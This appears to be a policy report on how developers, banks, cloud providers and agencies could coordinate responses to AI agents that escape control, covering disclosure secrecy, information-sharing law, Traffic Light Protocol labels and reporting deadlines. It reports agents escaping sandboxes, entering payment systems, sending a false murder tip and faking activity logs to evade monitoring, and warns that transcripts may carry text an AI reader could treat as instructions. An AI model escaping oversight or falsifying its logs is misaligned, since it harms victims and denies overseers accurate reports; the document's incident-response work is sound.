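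No single host reaches every organisation in the worked example, and connecting existing groups would be quicker than building one that includes them all. Alder's industry body and the bank's ISAC could exchange emergency contacts and agree beforehand which of them, or which agency, would act as coordinator.

### What Gold Eagle has done since July

The White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, on 14 July 2026 under an executive order from June. It was set up because AI systems find flaws faster than people can repair them. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it is based in the Treasury Department, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Officials said it was already receiving and checking flaws, but was still building a system to distribute them without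 leaks.

Gold Eagle's membership is only partly public. The White House described the participants as open-source software partners and infrastructure companies but declined to name them (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said developers of open-source AI models were also included (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*). SC Media expected Anthropic to take part, and noted that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not direct companies to make them (2026, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*).

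Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) described experts' doubts about Gold Eagle a month after its launch. Gold Eagle receives vulnerability reports through a platform run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said the centre lacked money for enough analysts and the Treasury lacked the relationships this work depends on. She also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. But she saw real value in a clearinghouse that checks reports, removes duplicates and tells everyone affected.

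Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the project and wanted the government to rebuild CISA. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Trump administration had severely weakened the agency and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. Some of the critics work for companies with rival projects or services to sell, but the shortage of analysts is a problem regardless of their interests.

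By 28 October, three and a half months after its launch, Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases and use AI to sort them, a CISA official said in MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. The official was describing capacity, and published reports up to late November give no count of the flaws Gold Eagle has helped to repair.

Its political leadership has also changed. Matishak (2026) reports in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that Cairncross was leaving his post by 20 November and that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director. The change came during a series of outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies. A Wall Street Journal report, published by Hindustan Times as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, attributed the outages to patches for flaws that AI had found. It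 did not connect the patches to Gold Eagle, but the outages are a good reason to include infrastructure operators when deciding how to install a patch.

Gold Eagle is not a response coalition for AI incidents. In Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, lawyers at Wiley advised companies to keep reporting active incidents through existing channels. In the fictional case, Alder could tell Gold Eagle about the software flaw that let its agent escape, but would need someone else to help trace the payments.

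### What secrecy cost in Spectre and Meltdown

Gold Eagle's unnamed membership raises the question of how many organisations to tell. The response to Spectre and Meltdown shows the trade-off. These are flaws in the design of computer processors that let a program read data it should not see, such as another program's passwords. Most computers had at least one of them. Google researchers began reporting the flaws to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. A small group of companies prepared repairs in secret and planned to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system, and press reports forced the companies to disclose the flaws on 3 January.

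Keeping the flaws secret gave the group about seven months to work on difficult repairs, with no known attacks using the flaws during that time. On the day of publication, Amazon said that all but a small single-digit percentage of the machines in its main cloud service were already protected, so its customers had benefited without knowing about the problem.

Organisations outside the group had to start their response from nothing. Smaller cloud providers learned of the flaws from the news, and several set up a shared chat channel to work out what to do. The developers of FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, heard about the flaws only in late December, and the developers of OpenBSD, a related system, were not told at all. The US government's computer emergency team also learned from public reports. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the government because it had seen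 no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws.

The CERT Coordination Center, which many organisations consult in such an emergency, first advised users to replace their processors, but soon advised them to install software updates instead. A briefing a few days earlier would probably have prevented the mistake.

The secrecy was defensible, but the group chose badly whom to include. Small cloud providers had to make the same repairs as Amazon, so they needed some of the same lead time. The emergency teams had few repairs to make but had to advise the public on the first day. Warning them shortly before that day would have been enough, and less risky than telling them in June.

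Secrecy is harder to justify when an agent is already causing harm. In 2017 the companies were hiding a flaw that attackers might not have found, but in the fictional case the agent is already inside the bank, so hiding the incident from its neighbours doesn't protect anyone.

### A small core and a wider circle

Tiered membership lets a coalition tell many organisations without asking all of them to decide, which matters because large groups usually decide more slowly.

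| Tier | Who belongs | What they do | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | The coordinator and the organisations that must act or supply essential evidence | Agree on urgent actions and carry them out | The full working record, subject to legal limits |
| Specialists on call | Forensic investigators, outside evaluators, experts in payments, biology or other fields | Answer particular questions | The evidence needed for each question |
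| Wider circle | Likely targets, other developers, public bodies, civil society groups | Check their own systems, send in evidence, warn the people they serve | Warnings, practical instructions and regular updates |

An organisation's tier depends on what it does in one incident, not on its size or prestige. In the fictional case, Alder, the bank, the cloud provider and the coordinator form the core. Birch joins it when Alder finds the leaked key, and can move to the wider circle once it has cancelled the key and checked for others. If a second bank finds the same program in its account, it should join the core that day, even if it has never signed a membership agreement.

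Each core member needs a named contact, a deputy and a clear statement of what either may do without asking a superior. If a company's representative cannot stop a machine at 3 a.m., the company can in practice only give advice. Specialists need contracts and security checks before an emergency, because arranging these can take longer than the incident lasts.

The wider circle is useful only if its members can act on what they receive. Open-source projects show the danger of sending more messages without more help. Reports and enquiries to the team behind OpenSSL, software that protects much of the internet's traffic, rose from about nine a month to about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. A coordinator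 should remove duplicate reports and tell each recipient what to do.

### Members who are hard to place

The developer whose system caused the incident has to be in the core, but it has reasons to describe the incident as small, brief and finished. Mehta would let developers' technical staff rotate through the defender groups but require them to withdraw when they have a conflict of interest. In the fictional case, Alder would supply its records and carry out the shutdown, while others judged the incident's severity and cause. The conflict-of-interest rule should also cover the terms of any outside review. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, OpenAI chose the dates that METR and Redwood Research examined.

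Including the bank's regulator creates a different conflict. The regulator is useful to the coalition because it can demand information from an uncooperative company, or allow the bank to miss a payment deadline while the bank checks for false orders. But the bank's staff may say less if the regulator attends every discussion, especially about their own mistakes. One compromise is to include a liaison officer who has no part in enforcement, with a written rule on what the officer may pass to colleagues. The regulator would still receive every report the law requires. The coordinator should say at the start that this arrangement cannot guarantee the bank immunity.

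Small developers may have nobody free to attend meetings, so an open-source foundation or a similar body could represent them until an incident involves their own software. The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded, but it can explain how the model behaves, publish a safer version and help others recognise the model's traces. Whoever is running a copy can stop it, and sites that distribute the model can remove it to slow its spread. For incidents involving open-weight models, the coalition therefore needs cloud providers and distribution sites in the core more than it needs the developer.

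Affected parties are hard to enrol in advance because nobody knows who they will be. Industry associations and ISACs can hold contact details for thousands of organisations, and the coordinator can use those details when an incident affects one of them. Nobody should have to join a coalition or pass a security check to be told that an agent has entered their computers. Once told, affected parties should have a say in repairs that could interrupt their services.

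Civil society groups can find incidents, as Transluce did on US government websites, and represent people who have no organisation to speak for them. They fit best in the wider circle, and can join the specialists when they hold relevant evidence. According to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026), the Super Intelligence Force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with civil society as well as AI firms and infrastructure operators. A group that has just found an agent's traces needs a contact who will answer and can reach the developer the same day.

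## Sharing sensitive information lawfully and securely

A named contact at another company can help only if both companies are willing to talk, and a company's lawyers may advise it to say nothing, for four main reasons. Exchanging information with a competitor might breach competition law. An early account of an incident might help somebody sue. Confidential details might become public. A regulator might use a voluntary report as evidence against the company that sent it. US law offers some protection against each of these risks, but Congress wrote most of it with outside attackers in mind, and it fits less well when a company's own AI agent caused the harm.

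| Concern | Protection in December 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges of cyber threat information | A wider exemption for AI risks was still a proposal in mid-November |
| Liability | The same Act protects the sharing itself; a White House task force has urged agencies to go further | Victims can still sue over the harm |
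| Loss of confidentiality | The Act blocks freedom-of-information requests and preserves trade secrets and legal privilege | It covers only information that meets its definitions |
| Use by a regulator | The Act restricts what agencies may do with shared information | Regulators can obtain the same facts by other routes |

### What the 2015 Act protects

The 2015 Act shares its initials with the agency CISA but is separate from it. It covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that companies exchange voluntarily. Indicators describe an attack or a weakness, for example by giving the address an intruder connected from. Defensive measures are ways to detect or block an attack. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), companies that exchange this information are exempt from antitrust liability for doing so, and nobody can obtain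 it through a freedom-of-information request. A company that shares it keeps its trade secrets and its legal privilege, which keeps communications with its lawyers out of court. The Act also largely limits federal agencies to using what they receive for cybersecurity.

Companies and their lawyers value the Act highly. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits it with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US telecommunications networks. Companies and the FBI worked together to contain the group and shared information with 80 other countries where the group had targeted networks. The law firm does not show that the companies would have withheld information without the Act. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the Act's lapse in October 2025 appeared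 to have a limited effect on sharing. But the lapse lasted only about six weeks, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the law, so it is weak evidence of what a permanent loss would do.

The Act protects a company from lawsuits over sharing information about an incident, but not from lawsuits over the incident itself. In the fictional bank case, if Alder tells the bank which addresses its agent used, the Act protects Alder from being sued for sharing them. The bank can still sue Alder over the 12 false payments that went out.

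Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* noted that the protection depends on meeting the statute's requirements, some of which are easy to miss in an emergency. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows has no direct bearing on the threat. A report to the federal government is generally protected from liability only if it goes through the Department of Homeland Security's process, so a call to the FBI alone may not be enough. The Act bans the use of shared information for enforcement against a company's lawful activities, so a developer whose agent broke into a bank should not assume that the ban covers the break-in.

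### Whether the Act is in force

Congress has extended the Act only through 11 December 2026, as part of a stopgap spending law. The Act first expired at the end of September 2025, after ten years. Congress restored it in November, let it lapse again briefly at the end of January 2026, and then renewed it until 30 September. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, had held up a longer renewal because he wanted it to address free speech concerns.

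The House's version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries were pressing Congress to keep the renewal in the bill. But the Senate had not begun debating the bill by early November, and *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) described the bill's future as uncertain after the elections. A lapse would also harm Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. Industry associations told House leaders that the administration considers the programme dependent on the Act.

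If the Act expires, it will still protect information that companies shared before then, but not what they share later. A coalition should therefore record when it shares each item. Its members also need a confidentiality agreement that does not depend on the Act, and they can sign it long before an incident.

### An incident with no attacker

Whether the Act covers a control incident depends on what the agent did. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or the information in it. The definition does not mention a human attacker. However, a lawyer could argue that an "effort" implies somebody who intends the harm, and some of the Act's examples of threat indicators refer to malicious activity. The likely answer therefore varies from case to case:

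- An agent uses a leaked key to enter a bank's payment system. The Act probably covers a description of the intrusion and the weakness behind it.
- An agent finds a way out of its test network but reaches nobody else. The Act probably covers a description of the flaw it used, because a security weakness counts as an indicator even if no one has attacked through it.
- An agent sends a false murder tip through a public form, as Anthropic's did in Philadelphia. The Act probably does not cover an account of this, because the agent did not defeat any security control.
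- An agent hires lorries with the developer's money. The Act almost certainly does not apply, unless the agent broke into an account to make the payment.

The bank is in a stronger position than Alder in the first of these cases because it sees an intrusion by an unknown party and can share that information without knowing whether a person or an AI agent was responsible.

The House's renewal may not close the gap. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* described provisions that would define AI and address its use for cybersecurity, but these might not cover harm that an agent causes outside cybersecurity. Until Congress settles the question, a cautious developer can put technical details of an intrusion or a flaw in one part of its message, which the Act is likely to protect, and share everything else in a second part under a confidentiality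 agreement.

### Competition law and the proposed waiver

An urgent technical warning carries little risk under competition law, provided it leaves out prices and business plans. Competition law forbids rivals from fixing prices, dividing up a market or agreeing to restrict what they sell. Telling a rival that someone has stolen its access key does none of these. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce US competition law, said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. The 2015 Act then added an explicit exemption.

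An agreement between rivals to slow down is harder to defend. If three developers agree to delay their next models until they have fixed a common flaw, they are jointly restricting what they sell, even if for good reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let competitors coordinate on safety. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest companies.

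OpenAI sees no need for an antitrust exemption. Its global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, NDTV Profit reported, and he cited safety cooperation between airlines as a precedent. On the same day, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He thought the companies were asking for barriers that would protect them from new competitors. His suspicion is a reason not to grant a broad waiver, but it also weakens OpenAI's position, because the FTC or a competitor could still challenge the cooperation in court.

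Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a limited antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. That bill had not become law by mid-November, so companies could not rely on the exemption.

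*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), a proposal in the House, shows in detail how such an exemption could work. It would cover information and assistance that companies exchange in good faith and exclusively for AI security. The risks it lists include AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down, so a control incident could qualify even if no attacker was involved. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove its good faith and its purpose. Recipients would need internal controls to prevent other uses of the information.

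Latta would also let companies coordinate a delay in training or releasing AI, if they first notified the Attorney General and the FTC in writing. The proposal's exemption for exchanging information explicitly excludes price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts, but its exemption for coordinated delays does not. Officials could ask a court to stop companies that acted in bad faith or unreasonably harmed competition. Even so, an omission like this would worry Ferguson. A response coalition mostly needs the information-sharing exemption, which is less controversial, because it can exchange warnings without agreeing on when to release products.

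### The November call to limit liability

In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force called reporting and repairing incidents a national security duty for AI companies rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Stan's (2026) *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* reported its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Force's head, Jay Clayton, said developers were responsible if their products hacked websites. He was also considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

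A month later the task force tried offering companies an incentive to share information. No official text of its recommendation appears to be public, and the two main accounts of its meeting on 12 November differ. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* cited an administration spokesperson's statement that members discussed how critical infrastructure providers could disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, reported an unnamed official as saying that the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. The official said that agencies' existing criteria for regulatory action might be out of date and might discourage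 companies from sharing.

The difference matters because infrastructure providers are usually victims, while an AI company may have caused the incident it is reporting. A power company that fears a fine for weak passwords has a good claim to protection when it warns others of an attack, but the claim is weaker for a developer whose agent carried out the attack.

Neither version gives a company much to rely on. An agency that followed the recommendation could promise not to penalise companies that report, but it could not stop a victim or a state government from suing. On 3 December the task force met companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed on dates for hiring auditors and setting up internal controls, but does not mention relief from liability. Until an agency publishes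 terms, a company's lawyers have little reason to change their advice.

### Whether protection weakens accountability

The main objection to protecting companies that report incidents is that people harmed by AI depend on liability for redress. *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Stein and Harris, 2025) makes the general case for liability, arguing that the public should be able to hold AI companies to account for injuries, as it can companies in other industries. If a report earned complete immunity, a developer could release a poorly tested agent, wait for it to do damage, and then escape liability by reporting promptly, leaving the victims to pay for the damage.

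Supporters of protection can reply that protecting a report does not require excusing the event it describes. In US aviation, for example, pilots have been able since 1976 to report safety problems to NASA instead of to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. The regulator can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported within ten days and the violation was neither deliberate nor criminal. The waiver does not cover accidents. A similar scheme for AI would give reports of near-misses broad protection, but a developer whose agent had harmed someone would remain liable for the harm.

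Another reply is that liability achieves little when nobody knows about the incident. CNA noted that in 2026 AI companies often disclosed agents' escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Protection could increase accountability if fear of lawsuits caused these delays, but the known cases do not show that it did. In Philadelphia, for example, most of the delay came before Anthropic had found the false tip.

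Protection also works better when a company that stays silent is likely to be caught. A pilot who breaks a rule knows that a controller may have seen it on radar. A developer may hold the only record that connects an agent to the damage, so it can often stay silent at little risk and has little reason to report in exchange for leniency. Outside checks would make silence riskier. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said the government should be able to verify companies' safety claims and pointed to existing product-liability law.

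The best compromise is probably to protect early warnings without weakening victims' claims. A regulator could agree not to use a company's first message as evidence for a penalty if the message was prompt and honest. The agreement would not cover companies that hid or destroyed records, and it would not affect compensation. This would remove one reason to delay reporting without reducing what companies owe for carelessness.

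### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Companies can create some protection for themselves by contract. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of their most advanced models. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. All six of its member companies took part in the pilot. The agreement covers three categories of information:

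- *Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and tampering with training data.
- *Threats* concern attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission. Members might share who is behind an attempt, how they are doing it and how to recognise them.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

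The agreement also restricts what recipients may do with the information. They may use it to detect threats and unusual behaviour, test models, develop them more safely, improve safeguards, and find flaws in their own systems. They may also use it for safety research, internal policies and incident response plans. All of these uses must serve safety or security. For example, a developer that learns of a new jailbreak may train its model to resist it, but may not use a rival's test results to plan a competing product. This gives the sender some assurance that it will not lose a commercial advantage by sharing a warning.

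The Forum claims that the agreement's first year led to concrete safety and security improvements at its member firms and helped produce resources for dealing with misuse. It published no examples or figures, so outsiders cannot judge how large the improvements were. It made the claim on 12 May 2026, two weeks before an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, so the claim does not cover how well the agreement worked in the incidents that followed. Information about those agents could have fitted the third category, which includes autonomy.

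The agreement lets members use shared information to prepare their incident response plans. It would be less useful to the bank in the fictional case, because the bank is not a member and needs help immediately. The Forum hopes to add other AI companies and explore sharing with governments. A response coalition could use the agreement's method of listing what members may share and how they may use it, and offer the same terms to an affected party on the day of an incident.

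### Labelling information with the Traffic Light Protocol

A company that decides to share information has to tell recipients how far they may pass it on. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) for this. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains the standard. The current version of TLP has four colours, one of which has a stricter variant. The examples here come from the bank case.

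| Label | Who may see the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | On a call, Alder's engineer describes an unrepaired flaw through which other agents could escape |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Alder sends the bank the part of the agent's transcript that shows how it moved through the payment system |
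| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know | Alder tells the cloud provider how to recognise the agent's program, so that the provider can warn customers who may have it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | The banks' information-sharing centre sends its members a list of addresses that the agent used |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The bank announces that some payments will arrive late |

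Under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), the sender chooses a label that shows how widely a message may be shared, and a recipient that wants to share it more widely has to ask the sender first. The label does not encrypt the message. TLP is a custom rather than a law, so breaking it has no automatic penalty, but a coalition can make the labels binding by writing them into its membership agreement.

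Senders often choose too strict a label because it feels safer. If Alder marks everything RED, the bank's representative cannot forward it to the engineer who would find the program. Alder could instead describe the unrepaired flaw in a RED message and the signs of the program in a separate AMBER one. Alder can also permit sharing beyond what the label allows. The bank would need that permission to tell the receiving banks about the false payments, even under AMBER, because they are not its clients.

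### What to put in the first message

The AI playbook of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with industry, includes a checklist for companies that voluntarily report an incident or a flaw. In outline, it covers:

- what happened, and when and how the company detected it
- which AI models, data and other systems are involved
- who is affected and how seriously
- technical evidence, such as addresses, file names and the methods used
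- who or what may be responsible, if the company knows
- what the company has done so far and what it plans to do

CISA wrote the playbook for exchanges with the government and its partners. A message sent directly to an affected party also needs a TLP label, a clear request, a way to check who sent it, and the time of the next update. The sender should separate what it has seen from what it suspects, so that the coalition can later combine the message with other members' reports. A company that can fill in only half of these fields should still send the message and mark the rest as unknown. The voluntary message does not replace any legally required report, which may have its own deadline.

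Before any incident, lawyers can approve a template with blanks for the facts. The person on duty can then fill it in and send it without asking a lawyer to review each sentence. The template should record observations, such as the time an agent connected, and leave out opinions about who was negligent.

### What to withhold

A useful warning rarely needs the most dangerous material that the sender holds. The table suggests what to send in its place.

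| Withhold | Why | Send instead |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Anyone who obtains the code can repeat the attack | The product and version affected, signs of an attack, and a way to block it |
| Dangerous biological detail | It could help someone make or improve a pathogen | The type of danger and its severity; approved specialists can examine the rest in a controlled setting |
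| Personal data | Sharing it may break privacy law and harm the people concerned | The number of records affected, or reference numbers that only their owner can match to people |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's controls | A description of the model's behaviour, or supervised access on the developer's own machines |
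| Working passwords and keys | Each copy is another chance for someone to use them | A partial key or a digital fingerprint that lets the owner identify it |

Some recipients need details that the general warning leaves out. The maker of a faulty product may need the exploit to test its repair, and a bank needs the payment references to put false payments on hold. The sender should give such material only to the recipient that needs it, separately from the general warning.

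An agent's transcript needs particular care because it may contain everything in the table. It may also contain text that another AI system could treat as an instruction, for example when the recipient asks an AI assistant to summarise the transcript. The sender should warn the recipient about this, and the recipient should open the transcript in an isolated system, with tools that cannot send messages or change anything.

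### A sample first message

Alder might send the bank this message:

> **TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Case 0417, message 1, 14:20 UTC.** An AI agent that Alder was testing appears to have entered your payment system at about 11:50 UTC today. Its transcript lists 40 payment orders. We attach their references, but we do not know how many you have sent. We have stopped the agent, but it may have left a program running in your cloud account. Please hold these payments, look for the program and keep your logs. You may share this message with your cloud provider, payment network and the receiving banks. To verify this message, please call Alder's security desk on the number your industry's sharing centre holds. We will send the next update at 15:20 UTC.

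The message to the bank leaves out how the agent escaped, because the bank can hold the payments without knowing this. Alder would send a different message to Birch, whose leaked key the agent used. In it, Alder would give a fingerprint of the key and the times the agent used it, and ask Birch to cancel the key. Birch can do that without learning the bank's name.

### Checking the sender

The bank has good reason to doubt Alder's message. A criminal could send the same words to make the bank freeze its customers' payments, or to get someone to open an infected attachment. As the message suggests, the bank should therefore call Alder on a number it obtained independently of the message. A familiar voice is not enough, because software can imitate it. Coalition members can exchange digital signing keys in advance, which let a recipient check that a message came from the holder of the key and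 that nobody has altered it. But someone who has broken into the sender's computers may be able to sign messages too, so the recipient should still call before taking any drastic action that a message requests.

Verification is harder when the two organisations have never dealt with each other. An information-sharing centre or a national cybersecurity agency can introduce them by confirming each one's contact details. If neither is available, the recipient can look up the security contact on the sender's official website.

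The bank can search its records for the payment references immediately, without waiting for the call, because the search does no harm if the message is false. It should verify the sender before it reveals confidential information, shuts down a service or opens the attachment on an ordinary computer. If the payments are about to go out, it may be reasonable to hold only those 40 while someone makes the call.

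### Keeping a separate channel

An intruder with access to a company's email or chat may be able to read the response plan, learn which password the staff will cancel next, or send false instructions in a manager's name. AI agents pose the same problem if they have access to internal systems. In early July, for example, OpenAI's responders found that somebody had administrator control of an internal service. A company in that position cannot safely assume that its other internal tools are private.

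The coalition therefore needs a channel that does not depend on any member's ordinary systems. It could use an encrypted messaging service with separate accounts, on devices that do not use a member's network or usual login system. A second chat room on the same company account would not help, because an intruder with administrator control could open both. Members should also keep AI assistants out of the channel, including those that transcribe calls or summarise messages, unless they have established that the incident cannot affect those assistants.

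The contact list also needs a phone number for each person, in case the messaging service fails, and each person needs a printed copy. Members should agree beforehand on who can move the discussion to the separate channel and how to announce the move without revealing the channel's details in the compromised system. They should test the channel regularly, including at night, to find numbers that no longer work.

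## Deciding when to call other organisations in

A contact list and a secure channel are useful only once somebody decides to call. Organisations easily confuse two separate decisions here. The legal decision is whether a rule obliges the company to notify an authority, and by when. The operational decision is whether to activate the coalition, that is, to call its members into a joint response. A company can meet its legal duty in full and on time and still receive no outside help.

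In the fictional bank case, Alder might send a complete and accurate report to a state office on the last day the law allows. But the office cannot recall a payment or cancel Birch's leaked key, and the bank needed both done within hours.

### What the law requires

The table lists the main rules for AI developers and for the organisations that their systems might harm.

| Rule | Who must report | What | To whom | How fast |
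|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that have signed it | Serious incidents involving their models | The same | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
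| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (December 2027 at the earliest) | Providers of AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful kind | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
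| New York's RAISE Act (January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Infrastructure operators, once CISA's final rule takes effect | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms |
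| US banking regulators' rule | Banks | Computer incidents that seriously disrupt their operations, or probably will | Their main federal regulator | 36 hours |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission rule | Listed companies | Cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors | The public | 4 business days after deciding that the incident is material |

Developers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. After the first report of an incident, signatories send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices.

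These deadlines suit oversight better than emergencies. Most of them run from the moment a company discovers an incident or judges it serious, so they don't help when discovery is slow. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. A 72-hour deadline starting that day would have expired on 23 July, a five-day deadline on 25 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August, by which time OpenAI had already shut down the last of the models involved.

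The AI rules also require a report to an authority but not to the affected party. California's 24-hour rule comes closest to an emergency call, but it applies only when somebody may be about to die or suffer serious injury, so false payments would not qualify. The bank might have no duty to report either, because 40 false orders may not seriously disrupt a large bank. The law might therefore require no report from anyone on the first day, although Alder, Birch, the cloud provider and several banks all have urgent work to do.

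### The Hugging Face intrusion under two laws

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said that the law was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable. Neither statement identifies the part of the threshold that the intrusion missed, but the law's definitions suggest an answer. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

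- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without authority, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

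An analysis prepared for the California Legislature described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The intrusion caused no known deaths or injuries and no damage on that scale, so it falls outside the first three categories. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators had narrowed the bill by, among other changes, limiting some categories to incidents that result in harm.

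The fourth category is less clear. Its exclusion covers only evaluations designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* nevertheless said the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local read the law similarly. Mission Local also noted METR's finding that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this was deception to get around monitoring, though the deception would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR published its analysis 16 days after the hearing, so the official may not have known about the faked logs.

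A developer that wrongly decides not to report takes a limited financial risk, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summary might mention a weak test environment, but it would arrive far too late to help anyone respond.

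GovAI, an AI governance think tank, reports in its September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that OpenAI notified EU authorities. GovAI's summary does not give the date of the notice or the rule behind it. The most likely basis is the Code of Practice, because OpenAI has signed it and it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately from deaths and injuries, but OpenAI may have notified them voluntarily. The notice did not visibly start a joint response.

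GovAI recommends seven changes to the reporting rules in the EU and the US states. Two would close most of the gap in California by requiring developers to report near-misses and incidents that their models cause during training, evaluation or internal use. Governments would also specify which data developers must preserve as evidence, and require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. The other recommendations are independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses, trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and a duty on developers to plan repairs. Authorities would check those repairs and make sure that other companies learn from them.

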